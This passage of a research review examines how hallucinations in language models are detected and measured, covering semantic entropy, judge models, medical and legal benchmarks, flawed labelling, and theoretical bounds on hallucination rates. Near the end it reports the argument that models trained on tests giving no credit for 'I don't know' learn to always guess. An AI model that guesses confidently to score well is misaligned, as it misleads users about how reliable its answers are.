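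Tests of the combined method used four open models, with trivia questions and conversational questions about a passage. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the method caught 82–91% of the error-prone trivia prompts and 57–71% of the error-prone conversational ones. Overlap in wording, the worst single score on trivia, caught 30–57% of the error-prone trivia prompts. The combined method improved only slightly on a good single score, beating the variant of semantic entropy by 0.7 percentage points on average across the eight combinations of model and dataset. Its main benefit is that it reduces the risk of picking a bad score.

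The guarantee doesn't cover these results, because Li and colleagues set the limits by trial to reach the 10% rate. They also acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong guarantee. Their labels may have made the task easier, since they counted a prompt as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 answers overlapped enough with the reference. A prompt with 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones therefore counted as error-prone, and measures of disagreement are well suited to finding such mixed cases. None of the questions came from a specialised field.

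### Tests in medicine and law

The most informative medical test is by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*. They took 1,644 questions from a private collection based on the UK membership exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, rewrote them to need short free-text answers, and had GPT-4o answer each one ten times. GPT-4o got about half of them right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable the model's wording was. The discrete version of semantic entropy scored 0.75. Making the sampling less random lowered semantic entropy's score to 0.71, presumably because it hid some of the disagreement between answers.

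The scoring slightly favoured semantic entropy because it counted an answer as wrong if the two largest groups were the same size. Ten completely different answers would therefore get the highest possible entropy and automatically count as incorrect, even if the answer shown to a user was right.

Three specialists then checked a random sample of 105 questions. With their judgements as the standard, the AUROC rose to 0.97. They found the grouping fully correct, with one meaning per group and no two groups sharing a meaning, for only 30% of the questions. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that even imperfect groups are useful, which the 0.76 supports.

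The 0.97 is harder to trust. When all ten answers formed one group, the specialists marked the group as correct for 90% of questions. They marked the answer with the lowest perplexity as correct for only 57% of the same questions, even though that answer belongs to the group. So the judgements seem to depend on how the specialists assessed groups as well as on whether an answer was right. The published percentages also imply that the 90% is based on only 21 questions, 19 of them marked correct, which is compatible with a true figure from about 70% to 99%.

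In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested a larger set of ten open models on 1,810 clinical multiple-choice questions. They grouped the ten answers to each question by the option chosen, which avoids the problem of grouping answers by meaning but makes the task easier than with free text. Semantic entropy was the best method overall. On common specialties, it had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86 for two reasoning models, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for average token probability. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC of all despite being one of the least accurate. Its answers varied when it was wrong, and semantic entropy relies on that variation to detect errors.

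Entropy scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Do No Harm?* (2026) measured semantic entropy in medical chatbots on the web and found scores of 2.5 or more in 21% of the most popular ones and 90% of the least popular. With ten samples, the maximum score is 2.30 in nats and 3.32 in bits, so a score of 2.5 is possible only in bits. These percentages also don't measure how many of the chatbots' answers were wrong.

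The evidence for law is much weaker. *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Dang, 2025), reports an AUROC of 0.85 for semantic entropy on 300 questions from the CUAD-QA dataset, with five GPT-3.5 answers per question. Checking whether the answers matched word for word gave 0.78, and token entropy gave 0.62. About 30% of the model's answers contained a hallucination, even though the relevant passage was in its prompt.

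This result deserves little weight. Dang describes CUAD-QA as questions about commercial contracts in the abstract, but as questions about court cases in the chapter with the results. Captions elsewhere in the thesis label other results "hypothetical" or "fabricated data". Five answers can also form groups in only seven ways, so the discrete score has only seven possible values and a developer has little room to adjust the threshold.

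### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can detect errors only when a model makes them inconsistently, so it misses errors that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their definition of confabulation excludes consistent errors learned from training data. In the women's health study, 21 questions each had a single group of answers, and the specialists judged the answer wrong for two of them. Those two questions had the lowest possible score, so any threshold that flagged them would have flagged every question.

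Further training on a narrow corpus could make such errors more common, because fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce statements from its training text. Suppose a general model gives an outdated dose 40% of the time, the current dose 40% of the time and something else 20% of the time. The entropy of those probabilities is 1.05, which is high enough to be noticed. If a developer fine-tunes the model on old guidelines and it then gives the outdated dose 98% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten samples will all give that dose and have an entropy of 0. Retrieval can have a similar effect, since every sample draws on the same passages and will tend to copy any mistake in them.

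That argument rests on how the method works, and there is little direct evidence for it. Testoni and Calixto found that their two biomedical models often appeared overconfident. They consider domain-specific tuning the likely cause, but they did not test this. On questions about procedures, one of the two, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, was the most accurate model, but its semantic entropy was the worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

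### The cost of extra answers

Generating ten answers to a question takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Comparing them adds less, since ten answers form at most 45 pairs, and Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model much smaller than the model that wrote the answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues found little benefit beyond ten samples for their own method. However, a meaning that the model produces 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) uses 100 samples as its reference for the true number of meanings in a model's answers.

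Checking long documents takes far more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into separate claims, had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. That makes 18 answers per claim, or 360 for a clinical note with 20 claims. A hospital could first screen notes with a detector that needs less computation and use this method only on the notes it flags, but it would then miss hallucinations in any notes the first detector failed to flag.

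Some methods avoid the extra samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on semantic entropy probes, which are simple linear models trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run, so they need access to the model's internals. Testoni and Calixto tried a simpler method for reasoning models, counting the tokens, the self-addressed questions and the uses of "Wait" in the written reasoning. A regression on those counts had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. It needs only one answer per question, but a developer has to train it on answers already marked right or wrong.

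## Benchmark tests of detectors

A benchmark for hallucination detectors is a set of outputs already labelled "hallucinated" or "sound". Researchers run a detector on the outputs and check its flags against the labels, which lets them compare similarity scores and semantic entropy with judge models. Judge models usually do better than plain similarity, but how much better depends on how the benchmark's errors arose and who labelled them.

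### How a judge model works

The simplest judge gives one verdict on a whole answer, so it doesn't show which statement is wrong. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini a document and an answer, asked whether the answer was faithful to the document, and allowed only the replies "faithful" and "hallucination". Two hundred checks cost about two cents.

A more thorough judge works in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "She takes warfarin 5 mg for atrial fibrillation" contains a drug, a dose and a reason.
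2. Find evidence for each claim in the source document, a database or the web.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a comparison of six detectors, turns the verdicts into a score:

score = 1 − (supported claims ÷ all claims)

A note with one wrong claim out of ten scores 0.1, so it would pass under most thresholds. A hospital could instead flag every note that contains an unsupported claim, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of claims. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, independently of one another, it will flag 46% of notes with 20 claims, all of them sound.

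An entailment model can replace the judge in the third step. Cherif's version retrieves five passages per claim and gives the claim the highest value of

probability that the passage supports the claim × relevance of the passage

The hallucination score is one minus the average of the claims' scores. Multiplying the probability of support by relevance can make a sound claim look doubtful. For example, a passage that supports the claim with probability 0.95 but has a relevance of 0.6 contributes only 0.57. In Cherif's tests, this method gave almost every answer a score of about 0.94, whether right or wrong.

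### Similarity against a judge

Sinha tested the combined similarity and entailment score on four datasets, again aiming to catch 95% of hallucinations. Two were Natural Questions and *HaluEval* (2023), the datasets that had needed such different thresholds. Natural Questions is a collection of Google searches, used here with swapped answers, and *HaluEval* contains false answers from ChatGPT alongside correct ones. The other two were WikiBio, which consists of biographies written by GPT-3, and RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries that six models wrote from source texts.

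| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

Sinha tested the GPT-4o-mini judge only on HaluEval, where it caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of sound answers. Sinha estimates that the combined similarity and entailment score would flag about 78% of sound answers at the same sensitivity. That is worse than flagging 67% of all answers at random, which would catch the same share of hallucinations but flag only 67% of sound answers.

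Sinha's conclusion that every method based on semantic similarity fails on real hallucinations, and that only reasoning works, is stronger than the results support. A pair of entailment models caught 93% of HaluEval's hallucinations but also flagged 57% of its sound answers. Discarding some of those flags at random would bring the pair down to the judge's 67% sensitivity with 41% of sound answers flagged, which is much worse than the judge's 7% but much better than 78%. Raising the threshold instead should give the same sensitivity with fewer sound answers flagged.

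Training improves detection even more. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval for a fine-tuned entailment model. Entailment methods can clearly do well on HaluEval, although this model may partly have learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes false answers.

Sinha also argues that older and newer models make different kinds of error, citing a reversal in the scores between HaluEval and WikiBio, but the averages show no reversal. Hallucinations scored higher than sound texts on both benchmarks: 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval, and 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio. Only the size of the gap differs. The WikiBio result is also very uncertain. About 92% of its 238 texts contain hallucinations, so the 50% false positive rate was measured on fewer than 20 sound texts.

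Sinha's reading of 30 examples from each dataset supports the argument better. It found that 73% of GPT-3's errors were invented facts, such as awards that the person never won, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. However, ChatGPT was prompted to produce the hallucinations in HaluEval, which were then filtered, and the HaluEval paper notes that the false answers look very similar to the correct ones. HaluEval therefore shows that ChatGPT can write subtle errors when asked to, but not whether its unprompted errors are subtle.

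RAGTruth is the best of the four datasets for judging performance on natural errors, because its errors occurred while models were simply doing the task. Sinha's false positive rate of 87.7% comes from only 65 sound answers, with a confidence interval from 77.2% to 94.5%. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a judge on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. It caught 94% of the hallucinations and flagged 29% of the sound answers. The two studies used different samples, but that can't explain a gap of almost 60 percentage points at nearly equal sensitivity, so a strong judge does have an advantage over plain similarity.

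The strongest evidence for similarity measures in medicine comes from *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of clinical texts with summaries by human experts. Van Veen and colleagues then checked which automatic measures agreed with the physicians' preferences. For correctness, BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, agreed most closely and did better than measures of word overlap.

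Even so, the correlations were only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. One reason may be that similarity is measured against a reference text, and these references contained errors. The physicians preferred the human summary in only 19% of cases and GPT-4's in 36%. One human expert had wrongly listed a urinary tract infection, so a model that correctly left it out would have scored lower on similarity.

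### Labels based on word overlap

A detector's benchmark score is only as reliable as the benchmark's labels. Many studies label answers automatically by their overlap with a reference answer, often measured with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then divides the sequence's length by the length of the answer to get *P* and by the length of the reference to get *R*. As with BERTScore, the overall score is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). A common rule labels any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination.

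This rule penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the only shared word is "Paris". *P* is 1/6, *R* is 1, and the score is 0.29. The answer is correct, but the rule labels it a hallucination. A detector that gives high scores to long answers will then seem to detect hallucinations even if it only measures length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the labelling method affects detectors' scores. It ran six detectors on answers from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to three sets of general questions. It labelled the answers once by ROUGE-L overlap and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the GPT-4o-mini labels. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference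 by the lower score.

The effect was much smaller for some combinations of detector and model. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760. Overlap labels therefore inflate only some results, but they make detectors hard to compare because they raise the scores of detectors that track answer length. Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's hidden states vary between repeated answers, had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

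Answer length was a strong baseline even with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompts included a few example answers, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was still better on average, but comparing meanings added only 0.02 for Mistral. If a study reports an AUROC of 0.75 without a length baseline, readers can't tell how much of that comes from detecting hallucinations.

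The judge's labels have errors too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and only 74% of those that the judge had labelled as hallucinations were wrong by their standard. The figure for ROUGE-L's labels was 40%. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for typical answers.

When the study compared several measures with the judge's labels, BERTScore had AUROCs of 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, while ROUGE-L had 0.88 and 0.83. At least for short factual answers, semantic similarity to a correct reference answer matched the labels less well than word overlap did.

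### Pooled scores and reversed scores

*HalluScan* shows two other ways a benchmark score can mislead. Cherif had four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answer 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. The models got 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions wrong, compared with 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

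The best detector was self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in each of its own claims from 1 to 10. Its AUROC was 0.688 when Cherif pooled all 600 answers. This number is hard to interpret because the datasets have such different error rates. Based on Cherif's error counts, a detector that scored each answer only by its dataset, with the lowest score for the multiple-choice questions and the highest for TruthfulQA, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, higher than any detector in the study. Within a single dataset, its AUROC would be 0.5. Self-evaluation had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.72 on the two datasets with extreme error rates, but only 0.56 on Natural Questions.

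The other problem is that Cherif reversed some scores after seeing the results. Semantic entropy, the judge and the retrieval method seemed to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so Cherif replaced each of their scores *s* with 1 − *s*. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so the original AUROCs are easy to recover.

| Detector | Before reversal | As reported |
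|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Judge | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | 0.546 | 0.454 |

The retrieval method was slightly better than guessing before the reversal and worse after it. For the other two methods, the change is small and could easily be noise. A useless detector will score a little above or below 0.5 by chance, and someone who picks the direction after seeing the scores can always report the higher one. On the multiple-choice questions, the reversal raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.30 to 0.70, but only five of those 200 answers were wrong. A fair test would choose the direction on one set of labelled answers and measure the AUROC on another.

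The judge's AUROC of about 0.5 is also weak evidence about judges in general, because Cherif ran all the language models on a single modest graphics card and so could use only very small ones.

### Over-flagging and overconfidence

Strong judges can instead flag too much. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 943 of the 2,675 RAGTruth answers, or 35%. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

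| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 60% | 3% | 16% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41% | 7% | 25% |
| Decider (Perplexity) | 31% | 3% | 26% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 21% | 14% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 29% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 2% | 70% | 80% |

Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol both have a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82.7%. But using the share of flagged answers as the hallucination rate would give 26% from one and 52% from the other. Jev's estimate is closest to the annotators' rate of 35%, but only because its roughly 190 misses offset most of its roughly 250 false alarms.

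Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be hallucinations that the annotators missed, or claims that it judged more strictly than they did. The judges' instructions were to flag any substantive claim that the source didn't support, even if it might be true. Only a second human review of the disputed answers could show how many of the flags were justified.

A hospital could try to reduce the errors by having people review a judge's low-confidence verdicts. This works only if the judge assigns lower confidence to verdicts it gets wrong. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the verdicts to which it assigns 90% confidence. To measure calibration, Liu, Xue and colleagues sorted verdicts into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by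 its number of verdicts.

This average gap was 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna and between 0.083 and 0.136 for the other four. Across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts. Reviewing only the remaining 12% would miss 69% of its mistakes. The comparison with the decision models is not quite fair, because GPT-6 Sol had to state its confidence as a number, while those models return probabilities directly.

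Confidence was more useful for deciding which cases to pass from one decision model to another. Liu, Xue and colleagues had the most accurate decision model judge every answer, then passed the answers it was least confident about to the next most accurate model. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two percentage points above GPT-6 Sol, at a small fraction of the cost. They chose the share of answers to pass on using the same answers they tested on, but choosing it on separate answers lowered accuracy by at most about half a point. The method helped little or not at all with contradictions within a text or failures to follow instructions.

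### Legal citations

The most detailed benchmark from a specialised field covers citations in American court filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 filings that contained fabricated citations. To test whether AI can catch such errors, they took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided, checked each one by hand, and found that only 42 were right.

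The judges in this benchmark are agents, meaning models that can search and read over many steps. The agent lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then looks up and reads the cases in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and searches the web if necessary. It updates its list after every step. GPT-5 took 15 steps per excerpt on average.

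With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. Its precision was 40.8%, so for every ten correct flags it raised about 15 false ones. Papers often combine precision (*P*) and sensitivity (*R*) into an F1 score, using the same formula as BERTScore and ROUGE-L.

GPT-5 had an F1 of 55.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had a higher F1 of 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% but a sensitivity of only 62.8%. A law firm checking a brief before filing might well prefer GPT-5, because missing a fabricated case is worse than looking up a genuine one, while a court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Opus. The share of errors caught also depended heavily on the type of error.

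| Inserted error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference of different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated ruling | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Page numbers were hard to check partly because about 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Gaps in the free database, CourtListener, also caused false alarms. The test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find, of which GPT-5 flagged 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% and Opus 11%. Gemini's rate was apparently so high because it often treated a failed search as proof that the case didn't exist. A better model can look for other evidence that a case exists, but no model or prompt can supply a page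 number that isn't in any free source.

There is less evidence for other specialised fields. *SiGHT* (2026) presents a detector for domain-specific models that has about 30,000 parameters and learns from artificially generated hallucinations, without human labels. It reports a relative gain in F1 of 47% over earlier detectors of the same type. This figure doesn't show the detector's actual F1, because a rise from 0.40 to 0.59 or from 0.60 to 0.88 would be a gain of about 47%. The two test sets, MSMARCO and RAGTruth, contain general questions. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* did test on scientific claims. Its best AUROC on these was 0.808, from a model pretrained on biomedical papers, compared with 0.977 for its detector on HaluEval.

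### Constructed and natural errors

Most of these benchmarks contain deliberately inserted errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces another such benchmark, explains that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, appear unpredictably, differ between models and are expensive to label. A researcher who inserts an error knows exactly where it is. *HalluPeer* (2026) shows how much work it takes to find natural hallucinations. Two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from a machine learning conference with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, or one for every 58 reviews.

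*Mycelium* (2026), an analysis of hallucination benchmarks, warns that good results on constructed errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. The clearest test of this is by Liu, Xue and colleagues, who ran their six judges on two sets of answers with factual errors. In FAVABench, the errors occurred naturally in answers from ChatGPT and Llama. In HADTest, GPT-4o inserted one error into each faulty answer. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the six judges.

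| Type of error | Natural (FAVABench) | Inserted (HADTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 58–67% | 73–80% |
| Invented or unverifiable | 55–71% | 85–95% |

Every judge had higher balanced accuracy on inserted errors than on natural ones, both for contradictions of known facts and for invented facts. Natural errors were not always harder to catch, however. GPT-6 Sol caught 83% of the answers with natural contradictions and 72% of those with inserted ones. Its balanced accuracy was still lower on the natural set because it flagged 48% of the answers without errors there, compared with 12% in HADTest. For invented facts, it missed 41% of the natural cases and 8% of the inserted ones. The two datasets also differ in their questions and annotation rules, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

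A natural answer can contain several errors, which makes it easier to flag because the judge needs to notice only one. On RAGTruth, Perplexity's Decider caught 57% of answers with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical models written by AI, notes that errors in a natural output can interact, so even experts find it hard to label each one separately. A benchmark with one inserted error per text avoids this difficulty, but its texts are less like real ones.

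Small choices in how researchers construct errors can greatly change the result. In one set of documents, Perplexity's Decider caught 91% of the contradictions inserted by adding a sentence but only 32% of those inserted by replacing one. In the legal benchmark, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson made up cases by citing non-existent law report series. An agent that knows the real series can reject such a citation without looking up the case. Fabricated citations in real filings can name a genuine series, so the 100% sensitivity for GPT-5 is probably too optimistic.

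Artificial errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala to English, describes earlier research that found artificial errors to be fundamentally different from real translation hallucinations. Some of the real hallucinations were completely detached from the source text. A similarity score should detect these far more easily than it detects a changed number.

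Inserting errors also assumes that the rest of the text is correct. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that were already in the legal briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson first counted these flags as false alarms, then checked them and corrected the labels.

Despite these problems, constructed errors are useful for finding out what a detector cannot do. If an agent cannot find page numbers, it will miss wrong ones whether a researcher inserted them or a model produced them. Constructed errors are much less useful for predicting how many natural hallucinations a detector will catch, because that depends on how common each type is. Given GPT-5's results in the legal benchmark, its sensitivity would be 97% if four in five errors were non-existent cases and the rest misstated rulings, but 76% if half were non-existent cases and half wrong page numbers.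 Both figures assume that natural errors of each type are as easy to catch as the constructed ones.

Detectors that learn from constructed errors need an additional check. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with very simple classifiers. For a specialised product, the most informative test set is a sample of its own outputs, labelled by experts who have not seen the detector's flags. If hallucinations were as rare as in the peer reviews, experts would have to read nearly 6,000 documents to find 100 of them.

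## What mathematical theory says about detection and rates

Benchmarks measure how well particular detectors catch particular errors. Theorists have studied what any detector could achieve and how low any model's hallucination rate could be. Their results apply to whole classes of systems, but only under assumptions that real products often don't meet.

### The detection game

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat detection as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. (The paper calls these sets "languages".) One of the worlds is real, but the detector doesn't know which. At every step, the detector:

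1. sees one statement that is true in the real world
2. asks a finite number of questions, either whether a statement is true in some world on the list or whether the language model can output it
3. guesses whether the model can output anything false.

Every true statement appears eventually, but an adversary chooses the order, and nobody tells the detector whether its guesses are right. The detector succeeds if, regardless of the real world, the order and the model, all its guesses are right from some step onwards. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that step.

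Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of possible worlds exactly when some algorithm can identify which one is real from true statements alone. Computer scientists have studied this identification problem since the 1960s, and no algorithm can solve it for most lists.

An example with numbers as statements illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose that the true statements in world *k* are the multiples of *k*, the real world is world 2, and the model outputs multiples of 3. The detector computes the greatest common divisor of the true statements it has seen. After 12 and 20 this is 4, which is wrong, but once 2 has appeared it stays 2. The detector has then identified the real world, so it can check 1, 2, 3 and so on against the model's outputs, and at 3 it finds an output that is false because it isn't even.

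The other half turns a detector into a way of identifying the world. The algorithm goes through the list and drops any world that lacks a statement that has already appeared. If the real world is the even numbers, the multiples of 3 drop out as soon as 2 appears, but the whole numbers never do, because they include every even number. The algorithm therefore also runs the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the whole numbers because they include 1, 3 and 5. Eventually, the first world on the list that passes both tests is the real one.

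Karbasi and colleagues present the multiples as a list on which no detector can succeed. This is a mistake, because a detector can always identify the world from the greatest common divisor, but the mistake doesn't affect the theorem. No detector can succeed on the following list of worlds. In world 0, statements 1, 2, 3 and so on are all true. In world *n*, all of them are true except statement *n*. The model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except world 0.

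The adversary shows the detector everything except statement 1. The detector must at some point guess "hallucinates", because world 1 may be the real one. The adversary then reveals statement 1, holds back the lowest-numbered statement it hasn't shown yet, and repeats this step each time the detector guesses "hallucinates" again. If the detector eventually stops making that guess for good, the statement still held back may be false, in which case the detector is wrong forever. If the detector keeps returning to that guess, every statement eventually appears, so the real world is world 0 and the detector has wrongly guessed "hallucinates" infinitely often.

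### What labelled errors change

In a second version of the game, the adversary has to show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this makes detection possible for every list of worlds. The detector flags a model if the model can output any statement that has appeared with the label "false", so it never flags a model that outputs nothing false. In the example above, if statement 7 is false, it will eventually appear with that label, and the detector will flag the model from then on.

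This proof uses a lookup rather than learning, and it works only because somebody eventually labels every possible statement, which no hospital could do. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong. Still, the contrast between the two theorems is a good reason to collect errors labelled by experts. True statements alone can't show whether a plausible statement is false or just hasn't come up yet. An analyst also needs labelled errors to measure a detector's sensitivity.

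Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection must be even harder in practice, because their game leaves out complications such as statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. This argument is only partly convincing, because practical detectors also get help that the game rules out. For example, a detector that compares a discharge letter with the patient's record can often identify unsupported statements directly. Practical detectors also don't have to be right every time, so GPT-6 Sol's 94% sensitivity on RAGTruth doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about being right in every case in the long run.

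The game also tests only whether a model can ever output something false, whereas a hospital needs to know how often it does. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that language models commonly give every possible text a nonzero probability, so nearly every real model can output something false.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum hallucination rate for base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained further to be helpful or accurate. Their argument has three steps.

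1. Take one statement at random out of the training data. The chance that the remaining data doesn't contain it equals the share of statements that appear exactly once. This share is therefore a good estimate of how often the next statement from the same source will be new. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.
2. A model that imitates the source well must also produce new statements about that often.
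3. If the new statements are arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, the model can't tell the true ones from the false ones. There are far more false ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

Step 2 requires the model to be calibrated, which here means that the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source. This differs from the earlier sense for judge models, where calibration meant that a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

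*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". The paper links the result to detection by using the model as a classifier, which accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. For example, if a model has no information on 20% of questions, the classifier will reject the correct answers to those questions. These answers make up 10% of the mix, so the model's error rate is at least about 20%.

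For arbitrary facts with one right answer each, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose a developer trains a legal model on 1,000,000 examples, each giving the day of the year a court decided a case. Of these, 200,000 concern cases that appear only once, and the other 800,000 cover 100,000 cases eight times each. Then *s* is 20%, although 67% of the distinct cases appear only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers. The table shows the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) with *s* fixed at 20%.

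| Training examples | Subtracted for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The rule of thumb that a base model gets at least 20% of such questions wrong is therefore guaranteed only for very large training sets, and many specialised collections are much smaller. With *s* at 20%, the formula gives no guarantee below about 330,000 examples. The minimum can't be raised much for large training sets, because Kalai and colleagues also show how to build a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*.

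### When the minimum applies

A model can avoid all mistakes about dates by answering "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen the case. The formula allows this, but with 1,000,000 training examples δ must then be at least 7.7 percentage points, because "I don't know" is far more common in the model's answers than in its training data. Base training tends to reduce this gap. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't close to zero, simply rescaling some of the model's probabilities would make it better at predicting text.

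Later training can worsen calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The minimum hallucination rate therefore doesn't apply directly to the finished products that hospitals and law firms buy. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", since a model trained to do well on those tests scores best by always guessing.

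The proofs also assume that the training data contains no errors and that the questions resemble those in the data. Errors in the data would probably raise the rate. Patterns among the facts could lower it, because a model can learn a rule such as "this dose depends on body weight" and apply it to cases it hasn't seen.

The theory excludes facts that appear many times in the training data, one of two exclusions that matter a lot for specialised models. Kalai and Vempala expect a large training collection to mention most books and articles repeatedly, so their theory does not imply that a model must invent references. The same should apply to well-known court cases. Invented citations to them probably have other causes, such as a model being too small to memorise all its training data.

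The other exclusion is errors that can be checked against a source document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why these must occur, because a system could compare its output with the source and remove them. Their theory therefore sets no minimum rate of unsupported statements in summaries of patient records, one of the rates hospitals care about most.

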